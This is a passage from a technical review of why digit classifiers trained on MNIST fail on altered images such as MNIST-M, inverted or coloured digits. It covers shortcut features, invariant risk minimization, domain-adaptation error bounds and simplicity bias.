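For an accuracy of 38 percent, k is (38 − 10)/90, or about 31 percent. The same calculation gives about 27 percent for pytorch-ada's result and 60 percent for the highest score in the table. In each case, the classifier evidently still picks up some information about the digit.

But the division into reading and guessing is only a model. Networks that fail in very different ways, and would need different fixes, can have the same average accuracy. A network with 95 percent accuracy on a third of the images and 10 percent on the others would score (95 + 10 + 10)/3, or about 38 percent. So would one with 98 percent accuracy on three of the ten digits and 12 percent on the other seven. A network could also average 38 percent by scoring 76 percent on half the images and zero on the other half, if it systematically misread that half.

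Grouping the test images by the brightness of the photo patch would help to distinguish two possible causes of the drop. If the network depends on white strokes against a darker background, accuracy should be high on dark patches and low on bright ones, even when the patches are smooth. If clutter is the main problem, accuracy should fall as the variation within a patch increases, on both dark and bright patches. A tester can measure the brightness from the margin around the digit without the original photographs, because difference blending leaves the patch unchanged wherever the digit image is black.

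A confusion matrix would show which mistakes the network makes, by counting how often it gave each of the ten possible answers for each true digit. If most of the errors were in the column for 8, for example, the network would probably be treating background texture as extra strokes. Errors spread over all the columns would look more like guessing. Adaptation papers usually print only the average accuracy, so no such breakdown is available for the scores in the table.

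### Plots of the network's features

Ganin and Lempitsky also recorded the network's response to each MNIST and MNIST-M image as a long list of numbers, taken from the last feature-extracting layer, just before the layers that choose a digit. They then plotted each list as a point on a flat page, blue for MNIST and red for MNIST-M, using t-SNE, a method that tries to place similar lists close together.

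Without adaptation, the blue and red points form largely separate clouds, which means the network's features differ between the two sets even though the digit shapes are the same. After adaptation, the clouds overlap much more. Ganin and Lempitsky report that, across their experiments, target accuracy tended to be higher when the overlap was greater.

A network trained on MNIST gave MNIST and SVHN images quite distinct features, while the features from a network trained on SVHN overlapped much more. SVHN has varied colours and backgrounds, so a network trained on it has already had to give similar features to digits that look quite different.

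These t-SNE plots preserve neighbourhoods better than distances, so the width of the gap between two clouds does not reliably measure how different the features are. The arrangement also varies with the method's settings and random starting point. More importantly, separate clouds do not necessarily mean wrong answers, because a network might record the background's brightness in some features and then ignore those features when choosing a digit. The plot also cannot show whether colour, texture or contrast polarity separated the clouds.

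There is a numerical alternative that avoids the distortions of a flat page. Ganin and colleagues describe the proxy A-distance, which comes from training a simple classifier to tell source features from target features. If its error rate on held-out examples is ε, the distance is

d = 2(1 − 2ε)

This measure is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it separates the sets perfectly. Ganin and colleagues calculated it for Amazon product reviews, where classifiers learned to predict whether a review was favourable from one kind of product and were tested on another. One older method of learning features made reviews of the two kinds of product easier to tell apart than they were in the raw data, yet it helped classifiers work on the new kind. Ganin and colleagues remark that this seems to contradict the theory behind their own method, which favours features that make source and target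 hard to distinguish.

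## Controlled experiments on what digit classifiers use

Difference blending changes several properties of an image at once, whereas other experiments change only one. Some researchers tested a trained network on images with a change that was absent from its training data. Others added a feature that predicted the label to the training images, then tested the network on images where that feature no longer did.

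### Swapping black and white

The simplest change replaces every pixel value x with 255 − x, which reverses the contrast polarity of the whole digit. Babaiee, Hasani and colleagues trained an ordinary convolutional network on MNIST and tested it on both the original and inverted digits (*On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields for Accurate and Robust Image Classification*, 2021). Over six runs, its accuracy averaged 99.1 percent (±0.2 points) on the original digits and 29.0 percent (±10.1 points) on the inverted ones. Networks with practically identical scores on the original digits therefore differed widely on the inverted ones.

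A filter of just two pixels shows how this can happen. Give the left pixel a weight of −1 and the right pixel a weight of +1, count black as 0 and white as 1, and apply a ReLU to the result:

| Position of the filter | Original pixels | Output | Inverted pixels | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left edge of the stroke | 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Inside the stroke | 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Right edge of the stroke | 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |

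As with the larger edge filter described earlier, the unit no longer responds where it used to. The later layers receive a map of right edges instead of the map of left edges they were trained on.

A second filter with the weights +1 and −1 would fill the gap. The two outputs together are

max(0, x₂ − x₁) + max(0, x₁ − x₂) = |x₂ − x₁|

which is the same for both polarities. A network trained on MNIST probably has filters of both kinds already, because every stroke has two sides. But the training loss gives the later layers no reason to treat them as interchangeable.

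Babaiee and colleagues built a network with filters for both polarities, modelled on cells in the retina, some of which respond to a bright spot with a darker surround and others to the reverse. The "on" filter has positive weights in the centre that sum to 1 and negative weights around them that sum to −1. The "off" filter has the same weights with the signs reversed. Since each filter's weights sum to zero, inverting the image exchanges the two filters' responses. The network feeds these responses into two parallel sets of layers. Trained without inverted digits, it scored 99.1 percent on the original digits and 93.9 ± 1.2 percent on the inverted ones.

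A network with a single fixed centre-surround filter scored 35.7 percent on the inverted digits. This suggests that a general emphasis on edges is not enough and that the network needs both polarities. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the single filter processed the output of the first layer while the pair processed the image itself.

Inverting an image reverses its edges and also turns the background, which is most of the picture, from black to white. Any filter whose weights do not sum to zero will respond differently over that whole area. The fall of 70 points therefore reflects the combined effect of both changes.

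In *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images* (2017), Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues had earlier reported a similar drop with LeNet-5, from 99.21 percent accuracy on ordinary digits to 34.65 percent on inverted ones. The network still recognized some of the inverted digits, but it answered 4 and 6 far too often. When they added shifted and mirrored copies of the digits to the training set, accuracy on ordinary digits barely changed (99.25 percent), while accuracy on inverted digits fell to 12.38 percent, close to guessing. They repeated this several times with similar results. They suggest that the extra images made the network "semantically" overfit to the training distribution, but this describes the result more than it explains it.

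Networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, lost less accuracy. Hosseini and colleagues' networks scored 78 to 84 percent on ordinary images and 39 to 48 percent on negatives, and the deeper networks did better on both. On German traffic signs, accuracy fell from 98.54 to 12.66 percent, where guessing would have scored about 4 percent. They attribute the difference to variety within each class, since birds come in many colours while stop signs all have the same ones. This explanation sounds right, although the two collections differ in many other ways.

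They also showed traffic signs to ten people, together with a chart of the classes. The participants scored 98.48 percent on ordinary colour signs and 97.31 percent on negatives. The experiment did not include inverted digits, but people would probably have little trouble reading black digits on white paper.

Reversed polarity can therefore cause a drop in accuracy at least as large as most of those reported for MNIST-M, even without any colour or texture. This does not show that it causes most of the drop on MNIST-M, because difference blending reverses the contrast only where the photo patch is bright.

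### Removing some of the detail

Experimenters can also remove some of a digit's fine structure while keeping its polarity. The Fourier transform splits an image into wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine ripples, and a program can delete some of these waves and rebuild the image from the rest. In *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, Jo and Bengio (2017) used this method to make two altered versions of SVHN and CIFAR-10. They kept only the broader waves in one version, and in the other they deleted each wave with a probability of 10 percent, using the same random selection for every image in a collection. They inspected the results and judged that the house numbers and objects were still recognizable.

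Very deep networks trained on one version of the images and tested on all three showed gaps of up to 28 points between their best and worst test scores. For networks trained on unaltered images, the gap exceeded 18 points, with poor scores on the version that kept only low spatial frequencies. Increasing the depth from 92 to 200 layers barely reduced the gap, but training on all three versions at once closed it.

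Jo and Bengio take this as evidence that networks learn "surface statistical regularities" instead of high-level concepts. The experiment establishes the weaker claim that a network's accuracy can depend on details people hardly notice. Their CIFAR-10 networks normally score around 95 percent, so even after a loss of 28 points they would classify about two thirds of the images correctly. The networks evidently also use some information that survives the filtering.

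They left out MNIST because its digits become hard to recognize after this kind of filtering. *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out* (2019) applied the same filters to MNIST anyway, training on two of the three versions and testing on the third. In one setup, the choice of filter was unrelated to the digit, while in another, the digits 0 to 4 had one pattern and 5 to 9 had another, so the filter became a shortcut. The hardest test combined this shortcut with randomly deleted waves in the test images.

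### The same red digits after different training

Coloured backgrounds allow a more direct comparison between an unfamiliar background and a misleading one. In a doctoral thesis, Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, replaced the black background of MNIST digits with a plain colour and left the strokes white. A network with two convolutional layers then had to classify all the test digits on red. Only the colours in the training set differed:

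| Background colours in training | Accuracy with all test digits on red (%) |
|---|---|
| Blue for all digits | 84.4 |
| Blue for 0 to 4, red for 5 to 9 | 50.7 |
| Red for 0, blue for 1 to 9 | 9.8 |

The network trained without red backgrounds was by far the most accurate. The network in the bottom row was trained on thousands of zeros with red backgrounds, which made it far less accurate. The MNIST test set contains 980 zeros among its 10,000 digits, so a network that labels every digit "0" scores 9.8 percent.

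The middle row fits the same explanation. The network's score is only slightly above 48.6 percent, the share of the test set made up of the digits 5 to 9. Robey reports that the network misclassified nearly all the digits from 0 to 4. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* reports the same pattern when inversion, rather than colour, distinguished the two halves.

The test with blue and red backgrounds covers only two colours, and if they are pure, a white stroke looks the same on both in the green channel. In a more demanding test, Robey trained the network on ordinary MNIST and tested it on digits with random background colours. The thesis gives the accuracy as 87.8 percent in a table but as below 70 percent in the caption of the corresponding figure, and does not explain the difference. Test accuracy fell as training went on, which Hosseini and colleagues also saw with their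 negative images.

If the random colours are spread evenly, the average contrast between stroke and background in this test is about half that of ordinary MNIST, which matches the earlier rough estimate for MNIST-M's difference blending. Unlike MNIST-M, the test has plain backgrounds with no texture, and its white strokes are never darker than the background in any channel, so the main polarity never reverses. (Some grey pixels at the edges of strokes can still be darker than a bright background.) Even the lower of Robey's two accuracy figures is above every source-only accuracy reported earlier for MNIST-M. Weaker contrast and new colours therefore probably do not explain the whole drop on MNIST-M, and reversed polarity or texture probably also contributes. The size of that contribution is uncertain because Robey's network was not tested on MNIST-M in the earlier comparison.

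### A shortcut one pixel wide

A shortcut can be as small as a single pixel. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) made two data sets called shiftMNIST. In the binary version, they added one pixel near the left border of each training image, with its position indicating the digit, and left it out of the test images. In the textured version, they put each digit class on its own type of texture in the training images, then paired digits and textures at random in the test images.

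| Training method and network | Binary version: test error (%) | Textured version: test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, ResNet | 73.80 | 87.83 |
| Ordinary training, invertible network | 57.09 | 73.71 |
| Modified training, invertible network | 34.73 | 59.99 |

The ResNet made no errors on the training images of either version. On the textured test, random pairing gives about one digit in ten the texture of its own class. A network that used only texture would therefore have an error rate of about 90 percent, and the ResNet's was close to that.

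The result on the binary version is more surprising, because its test images are ordinary MNIST digits with nothing misleading in the background. They differ from the training images only in lacking the one-pixel code. A network that had learned the digit shapes as well as the code could have classified them easily. The ResNet got nearly three quarters of them wrong, so it had evidently learned rather little about shape.

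Jacobsen and colleagues trace this to the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. If the extra pixel alone pushes that probability close to 1, the loss is already close to 0, and learning the shapes would barely reduce it further. They call the result excessive invariance, because the network's output stays the same when the digit changes.

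They tried to fix this with an invertible network, which keeps all the information in the image. Ten of its outputs serve as class scores, and the rest normally play no part in the decision. The modified training adds a second classifier that predicts the digit from those remaining outputs, and penalizes the network when the prediction is correct. This pushes information about the digit, including its shape, into the ten scores. The method reduced the errors considerably, but the network still misclassified 35 percent of ordinary MNIST digits, which is a very poor result.

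### Colored MNIST

In shiftMNIST, the planted cue and the digit's shape both determine the label. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced Colored MNIST, in which the planted cue, colour, predicts the training labels better than shape does. The colour is in the digit itself and the background stays black, so this is not a background shortcut, but the test works the same way.

The construction first gives the digits 0 to 4 the preliminary label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1. It then flips this label with a probability of 25 percent to get the final label y. Finally, it sets a colour code z equal to y, flips z with probability pₑ, and colours the digit red if z is 1 and green if z is 0.

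The flip probability pₑ depends on the environment, which is the paper's term for a part of the data collected under one set of conditions. pₑ is 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment. Colour therefore predicts the label correctly 80 and 90 percent of the time in the two training environments, but 10 percent of the time in the test environment. Shape predicts it correctly 75 percent of the time in all three, and a classifier that uses only shape cannot be expected to do better, because the remaining labels are deliberately wrong.

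| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Best possible with shape alone | 75 | 75 |

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization, minimizes the average error over all the training images. Across the two training environments, colour predicts the label correctly 85 percent of the time. When colour and shape disagree, colour is more likely to be right, so a classifier that uses both can't be expected to exceed 85 percent on new images from these environments. The network's training accuracy of 87.4 percent in the table suggests that it also memorized some of the flipped labels. Its test accuracy of 17.1 percent is slightly above the 10 percent that colour alone would give, so shape had some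 influence too.

The network was trained to predict labels in the training environments, where colour was the best predictor available, so it would be odd to call its reliance on colour a failure of training. Colour's accuracy differs between the two environments, which is the only sign that it is unreliable, and pooling the images removes that information.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses that clue. It looks for a score that has the same relationship to the label in every training environment. In practice, it minimizes

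Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rₑ(w · Φ)‖² ], with the slope taken at w = 1

where Φ is the score that the network calculates for an image, Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, and w is a number that multiplies the score. The second term measures how much the loss in that environment would change if someone scaled the score up or down a little. It is zero when the score already has the best scale. The constant λ sets how much this counts.

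With the usual loss, if a score is based on a cue that is right with probability q, its best size is ln(q/(1 − q)). If the score depends only on colour, the best size is 1.39 in the training environment where q = 0.8 and 2.20 in the one where q = 0.9. No single score suits both, so the penalty stays above zero. For shape, q is 0.75 in both environments, so the best size is 1.10 in both and the penalty can be zero. A large λ therefore favours shape over colour.

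IRM raised the test accuracy to 66.9 percent, a large improvement but still about six points below a network that never sees the colours. This result depended on carefully chosen settings. According to *Fishr* (2021), these came from a random search over 50 trials, which selected a λ of about 91,257 and a warm-up of 190 rounds out of 501.

Later experiments with other versions of Colored MNIST were less encouraging. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) swapped the roles of the two cues, so that the label had a stable relationship to colour and a changing one to shape. The IRM formula makes no distinction between the two cases, but the practical version of IRM failed more visibly when colour was the stable cue. Its success on the original data set therefore depends partly on how that network processes colours and shapes.

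*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tried the original IRM code on a data set with two colours for each label. It divided the training images into environments in two ways, one of which mixed the colours 60:40 in one environment and 40:60 in the other. IRM was no better than ordinary training in either case, while a network given only grey digits worked perfectly. This result is to be expected if the two labels had no colours in common, because each colour would then predict its label perfectly in every environment, and IRM could not detect from the training data that the relationship would break.

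### Which cue a network prefers

Colour predicted the training labels better than digit shape did in Colored MNIST, but the single pixel in binary shiftMNIST was no more predictive than the whole digit, so predictiveness doesn't explain why classifiers preferred it. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, studied such preferences using artificial images with ten features (three shapes, three textures and four coloured circles) on a black background. Each class in a training set had two features, such as a plus sign and a blue circle, and either one was enough to identify the class. They then showed the trained ResNet18 a plus sign from one class beside a circle from another and recorded which class it chose.

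The network generally preferred the feature that covered more pixels. When Wolff and Wolff swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the preferences reversed. With size controlled, they found no general preference for colour, shape or texture. The network's preference for a feature weakened if the feature's colour varied between images, if it resembled a feature of another class, or if it was missing from some images in its own class. They summarize these results as signal minus noise, where the signal is the number of pixels the feature covers and the noise is everything that makes the feature less consistent.

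Textured shiftMNIST fits this account well, because the texture fills all the space around a thin stroke. Binary shiftMNIST fits only if consistency can far outweigh size. A single pixel is about as weak as a signal can be, but it was in the same place for every 7 in the training set, while handwritten sevens vary widely. Wolff and Wolff's formula does not specify how many pixels offset a given amount of noise, so it could not have predicted this result. Theoretical work on simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to favour simpler cues, addresses the same question.

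### Digits on reserved photographs

The experiment that looks most like MNIST-M comes from a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology. Hidayat (2026), in *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, placed MNIST digits as black silhouettes on CIFAR-10 photographs. This is student work on an artificial task, but its design separates a misleading background from an unfamiliar one unusually well.

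For each digit class, Hidayat reserved N photographs that no other class could use. Each training digit was paired with one of its class's photographs throughout training, so the background always identified the label. When N is 1, all the sevens have the same photograph behind them, and a network needs to recognize only ten photographs to classify every training digit, compared with 640 when N is 64. Hidayat tested N at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64.

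Hidayat ran two tests. The shuffled test reused the training photographs but reassigned the sets to different digits, so the backgrounds were familiar but usually misleading. The new-background test used photographs from a separate pool not used in training. For the shuffled test, Hidayat also measured the background-follow rate, the share of images for which the network predicted the digit paired with the photograph in training.

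The main network was a version of LeNet with about 62,000 parameters. Hidayat generated five data sets for each N and trained on each from four different starting points. The thesis also tests ensembles, which average the digit probabilities from eight separately trained networks.

| Photographs per class | Test | One network: accuracy (%) | Eight networks: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Shuffled backgrounds | 37.5 | 42.1 |
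| 4 | New backgrounds | 45.7 | 67.6 |
| 8 | Shuffled backgrounds | 71.3 | 88.4 |

With one photograph per class, the background-follow rate was near 100 percent, and averaging several networks did not help because they had all learned the same shortcut. With eight photographs per class, the rate was 26.9 percent for one network and 16.3 percent for the averaged networks. With 32 or more, a single network scored above 91 percent on the shuffled test.

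The ensemble's accuracy of 88.4 percent and follow rate of 16.3 percent add up to more than 100 percent, which is possible only if some digits in the shuffled test still had photographs from their own class. Randomly reassigning ten sets leaves one in place on average. If one set stayed in place in this test, even a perfect classifier would have a follow rate of about 10 percent, and a network that used only the background would have an accuracy of about 10 percent. At N = 8, following the background would then account for roughly 17 of the single network's 29 percentage points of error and about 6 of the ensemble's 12.

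Hidayat checked that the silhouettes were readable by training the same network on digits without photographs. The network scored about 94 percent even at N = 1, so the way the digits were cut out did not cause the poor results with photographs, though this is well below what LeNet usually scores on MNIST.

Two networks larger than LeNet did worse than it on the shuffled test. At N = 8, LeNet scored 71.3 percent, a network with about 175,000 adjustable numbers scored 13.0, and one with about 369,000 scored 26.6. Hidayat suggests that a larger network can memorize more photographs and so has less need to learn the digits. This may be part of the reason, but size alone can't explain the results, because the larger of the two networks did better than the smaller. Both also have a different design from LeNet, and some of their training runs failed. Hidayat excluded runs that scored below 90 percent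 with the original pairing of digits and photographs. At N = 64, this removed half of the runs for the smaller of the two. At N = 8, it removed none of that network's runs and one in ten of the larger one's.

The choice of loss mattered just as much. The results in the table come from training with mean squared error, the average squared difference between the network's ten outputs and the correct answer (1 for the right digit and 0 for the others). With cross-entropy, a single LeNet scored 33.1 points lower at N = 8, at about 38 percent, and the ensemble scored 51.1 points lower. At N = 64, cross-entropy did better by 2.7 points. Most of the other networks in this section probably used cross-entropy, which may partly explain their dependence on shortcuts.

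Increasing N makes the shortcut harder to memorize, but it also shows the network a greater variety of backgrounds behind each digit, which could help it learn to ignore them. The shuffled scores cannot separate these effects. Adding a training set with the same number of photographs, paired with digits at random, would have separated them.

The shuffled and new-background tests measure different things about the same trained network. At N = 4, the ensemble was 25.5 points more accurate on new photographs than on familiar ones associated with the wrong digit, and the single network was about 8 points more accurate. In both cases, misleading backgrounds reduced accuracy more than unfamiliar ones, as they did with Robey's red digits. But Hidayat's new-background test does not isolate the effect of unfamiliarity, because the network had already learned to use backgrounds and may therefore have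 learned less about digits. Robey's blue-to-red test avoids this problem because a background that is always blue cannot help distinguish digits.

MNIST-M has the same limitation as the blue-to-red test, with harder backgrounds. The backgrounds do not indicate a wrong label that the network could follow, so a background-follow rate cannot be defined. The low scores measure failure on unfamiliar images. They do not show whether the same network would have used a background shortcut if the training set had contained one.

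## Theory of why good training accuracy does not carry over

The simplest explanation for errors on unfamiliar backgrounds involves weights that training never changes. It is easiest to see in a network whose first layer is fully connected, which means that each unit has a separate weight for every pixel. Training changes the weight wᵢⱼ from pixel i to unit j in proportion to the slope of the loss:

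∂L/∂wᵢⱼ = δⱼ × xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the value of the pixel and δⱼ is the error signal, the slope of the loss with respect to the unit's total input. If a pixel is black in every training image and black counts as 0, the slope of the loss with respect to the weight is always 0, so the weight keeps its random starting value. This is harmless on MNIST because the weight only multiplies zeros. When a photograph in MNIST-M makes the pixel nonzero, the weight adds an arbitrary amount to the unit's input.

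Only 67 of the 784 pixels are black in all 60,000 MNIST training images. Each digit is positioned by its centre of mass, not by the middle of its 20 by 20 pixel box, so strokes often extend into the margin. Centring the boxes would have left the 384 pixels outside them empty.

In an untrained network, these 67 pixels could add noise equal to roughly 40 percent of a unit's typical response to a digit. With random weights of equal spread, the typical size of a response is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Counting white as 1, that sum is about 88 for an average MNIST digit. If a photograph gives each of the 67 pixels a value of 115 out of 255, they contribute 67 × (115/255)², or about 13.6, so the ratio of noise to typical response is √(13.6/88), or about 0.39. Training usually enlarges the weights that matter for classification, so the ratio is probably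 lower in a trained network, and lower still if the training method shrinks all weights towards zero.

That is not negligible, but it seems too little to explain a drop of 40 or 50 points. But the argument also applies to patterns of pixels. The total change to a unit's weights is a sum of training images, each multiplied by some number. If a pattern has no overlap with any training image (multiplying the two pixel by pixel and adding up the results gives 0), the unit responds to it exactly as it did before training. The colour differences discussed earlier are such patterns, because every MNIST image has three identical channels.

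If subtracting an average from the pixels turns black into −33, as in the earlier example, training does change the 67 weights, but all by the same amount, because the 67 pixels have the same value in every image. The differences between the weights stay as random as before. This shared change acts like an extra bias fitted to black pixels, and it becomes wrong when a photograph replaces them.

### What changes in a convolutional network

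The networks in the MNIST-M experiments are convolutional, so the argument does not apply to them directly. A filter uses the same 25 weights at every position, and each weight lies over a stroke at some position, so training adjusts all of them.

When a classifier trains on MNIST, its first-layer filters get a gradient only from strokes on flat black. Where a filter covers only background, the pixels are zero, so that position adds nothing to the gradient of its weights and the filter outputs just its bias. The later layers therefore learn to read digits from feature maps that are constant everywhere except near the stroke. On a photograph, the maps vary everywhere, and the later layers had no training examples from which to learn to ignore that variation.

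Later layers can also have untrained weights. The slope for a weight in a later layer is also an error signal times an input, but the input is the output of an earlier unit. So if a ReLU unit outputs 0 on every MNIST image, its outgoing weights stay at their starting values. If a photograph's texture then activates the unit, those weights add noise, just as the weights from black pixels do. The number of such units in a typical MNIST network would have to be measured, and it probably varies with the design and the random seed.

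### A bound on the target error

A more general theory asks how large the target error can be, given what a researcher can measure without target labels. Its best-known result is a bound by Shai Ben-David and colleagues, which Ganin and colleagues cite as the basis of their method. Write R_S(f) and R_T(f) for the error of a classifier f on the source and target data. Leaving out terms for the limited number of examples, the bound is

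R_T(f) ≤ R_S(f) + d + λ

The last term, λ, is the error of the best joint classifier, which is the lowest value of R_S(g) + R_T(g) that any classifier g of the same type can reach. The middle term, d, is a divergence, which measures how much the source and target images differ for classifiers of that type. In *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) define it as the largest gap, over all pairs of these classifiers, between the probability that the two disagree on a source image and the probability that they disagree on a target image.

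To prove the bound, let g be the best joint classifier. If f is wrong on a target image, then either g is wrong too or f and g disagree, so R_T(f) is at most R_T(g) plus the probability that f and g disagree on the target. This probability is at most d higher than on the source. On the source, f and g can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so the probability that they disagree is at most R_S(f) + R_S(g). Combining these three inequalities gives the bound.

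Ganin and colleagues use a related divergence that is easier to estimate. It involves a single classifier that tries to detect target images, and equals twice the largest possible gap between the share of target images it flags and the share of source images it flags. Suppose the detector has an error rate of e on equal numbers of both. Its errors are the flagged source images and the unflagged target images, so

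e = ½ × [flagged source share + (1 − flagged target share)]

Rearranging this gives a gap of 1 − 2e, and doubling it gives 2(1 − 2e), the proxy A-distance described earlier.

For MNIST and MNIST-M, e is close to 0. A program can separate the two sets almost perfectly by checking whether any pixel has unequal colour channels. The proxy is therefore about 2, or about 1 on Johansson and colleagues' scale, which leaves out the doubling. The joint error λ is small, because networks trained on labelled MNIST-M images reach 96 to 99 percent and one network with enough capacity can learn both sets. Taking 0.01 for the source error, 1 for the divergence and 0.05 for λ gives

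R_T(f) ≤ 0.01 + 1 + 0.05 = 1.06

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound allows any result. It is consistent with Ganin and colleagues' 52.25 percent accuracy on MNIST-M, but it would be equally consistent with 0 or 99 percent.

Any guarantee of MNIST-M accuracy based on MNIST accuracy has to be loose, as two imaginary classifiers show. The first reads the digits in both sets correctly. The second gives the same answers on grey images but adds one to the digit when the image is in colour, so that a 3 becomes a 4 and a 9 becomes a 0. Both get every MNIST digit right, but the second gets every MNIST-M digit wrong. Unlabelled MNIST-M images do not help to choose between them. Johansson and colleagues point out more generally that learning is impossible in such a case without further assumptions.

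Real networks do far better on MNIST-M than the second classifier, so their architecture and training must favour some solutions over others. The bound does not reflect this preference because it holds for every classifier of the given type, including ones that training would never produce.

### When the source data do not cover the target

The shift from MNIST to MNIST-M is a covariate shift: the distribution of images changes, but the relationship between an image and its label does not. The classical remedy, importance weighting, multiplies the loss on each source image by p_T(x)/p_S(x), the ratio of its probability in the target data to its probability in the source data, so that images typical of the target count for more. This works only if the source data cover everything in the target. Johansson and colleagues use MNIST-M as an example where this condition fails, because full-colour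 images have probability zero in MNIST. Reweighting images with black backgrounds therefore cannot supply the photographic backgrounds found in MNIST-M.

They propose a bound that penalizes only the parts of the target that the source does not cover. Unlike the older bound, it gives the exact target error when the two distributions are identical. But in its basic form, it is uninformative when the distributions do not overlap at all, as with the raw pixels of MNIST and MNIST-M.

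They still think one set of features could probably work for both datasets. Networks trained only on MNIST have reached more than 55 percent accuracy on MNIST-M, and networks that also saw unlabelled MNIST-M images have passed 80 percent. Neither result would be likely if the two datasets had no useful features in common.

### Why matching features is not enough

The bound suggests keeping the source error low while learning features that have the same distribution in the source and target data, which makes the divergence small. Domain-adversarial training is the best-known method of this kind. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the source error is zero and the feature distributions are identical, but the target error is still 100 percent.

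Each "image" in the example is a single number x. Source numbers are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and target numbers between 1 and 2. The feature is x + 1 for source numbers and x − 1 for target numbers.

| Data | Range of x | Label | Range of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | −1 to −½ | 0 | 0 to ½ |
| Source | −½ to 0 | 1 | ½ to 1 |
| Target | 1 to 1½ | 1 | 0 to ½ |
| Target | 1½ to 2 | 0 | ½ to 1 |

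Before the change, labeling x as 1 only when it lies between −½ and 1½ classifies every example correctly. Afterwards, the source and target features have the same distribution, but each feature value has opposite labels in the two sets. At each value, any classifier is therefore right on one set and wrong on the other. Its two error rates add up to 1, so reducing the source error to 0 raises the target error to 1.

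The bound still holds because λ has risen from 0 to 1. A method that matches features cannot detect this, since measuring λ requires target labels. With digits, the same thing would happen if the features of MNIST-M 3s landed among those of MNIST 8s, and vice versa. If both digits were equally common, the overall distributions would still match. *Invariant Risk Minimization* gives another example where matching features does worse than guessing, although plain training on the source would have worked.

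Zhao and colleagues also proved that matching features makes some errors unavoidable when the labels occur in different proportions in the two sets. This result does not restrict adaptation from MNIST to MNIST-M, because the two sets have almost the same mix of digits. Johansson and colleagues changed that mix by removing whole digit classes from the target. With MNIST-M as the target, matching helped when the imbalance was small, but as the imbalance grew, it became no better than training on the source alone.

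The same experiments suggest where source-trained networks go wrong. Johansson and colleagues trained networks with different strengths of feature matching, including none. They then froze the features and refitted the rest of each network using target labels. The refitted networks were almost as accurate as networks trained on the target from the start. Most of the information about the digit must therefore survive in the features, even on photographic backgrounds, and the later layers fail to use it correctly. However, the refitted layers may have corrected many of the features' flaws, so this result does not show that the features were already adequate.

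Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, turn this kind of test into a breakdown of the total error. They compare four error rates:

1. The trained network's error on its training data.
2. The error on the target after refitting the last layer with target labels.
3. The error on the target after refitting the last layer on both sets together.
4. The error of the original network on the target.

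A large rise from the first to the second means the features have lost information about the label. A rise from the second to the third means the features are usable in each set but arranged so differently that no single last layer works for both. A rise from the third to the fourth means a suitable last layer existed but training did not find it. Johansson and colleagues' result suggests that the first rise is small for MNIST-M, but it does not distinguish between the other two.

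Galstyan and colleagues found that the main source of error varied with the method, the data and the length of training. On Colored MNIST, most methods learned features that matched across the training environments but not in the test environment. They conclude that matched features are neither necessary nor sufficient for accuracy on new data.

### Simplicity bias

All these results concern what a classifier can do, whereas theories of shortcuts concern which of several workable solutions training will find. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) call a feature simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to get the best accuracy from it. A feature is as simple as possible if one cut-off separates the two classes. If the classes alternate in five bands along a line, the boundary needs four cut-offs.

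In one experiment, networks were trained on data with one simple feature, which separated the classes with a single cut, and many banded features. Each feature predicted the label perfectly, but the networks used only the simple one. Scrambling all the banded features did not affect their answers, while scrambling the simple feature reduced their accuracy to chance. This held even with 249 banded features. When the simple feature was removed from the training data, the networks learned the banded ones and reached 100 percent accuracy, so they were capable of using them.

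For their main image experiment, Shah and colleagues stacked an MNIST digit on top of a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class had a 0 above a car, and the other had a 1 above a truck. Four large networks reached 100 percent accuracy and depended entirely on the digit. Swapping the photographs at random had no effect on their answers, although one of the networks, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4 percent accuracy when it could not use the digit.

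The preference for simple features can lower accuracy even on ordinary test data. When the simple feature predicted the label correctly only 95 percent of the time and the banded features always did, small networks still relied on the simple one and scored 94 to 95 percent.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer. The weights on the simple feature grow quickly, while those on a more complex feature stay close to their starting values. The same happens to the weights on always-black pixels, but because those pixels never vary, whereas the complex feature varies and predicts the label. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations relied on partly artificial data because there was no general definition of a feature. They give a definition for networks with one hidden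 layer.

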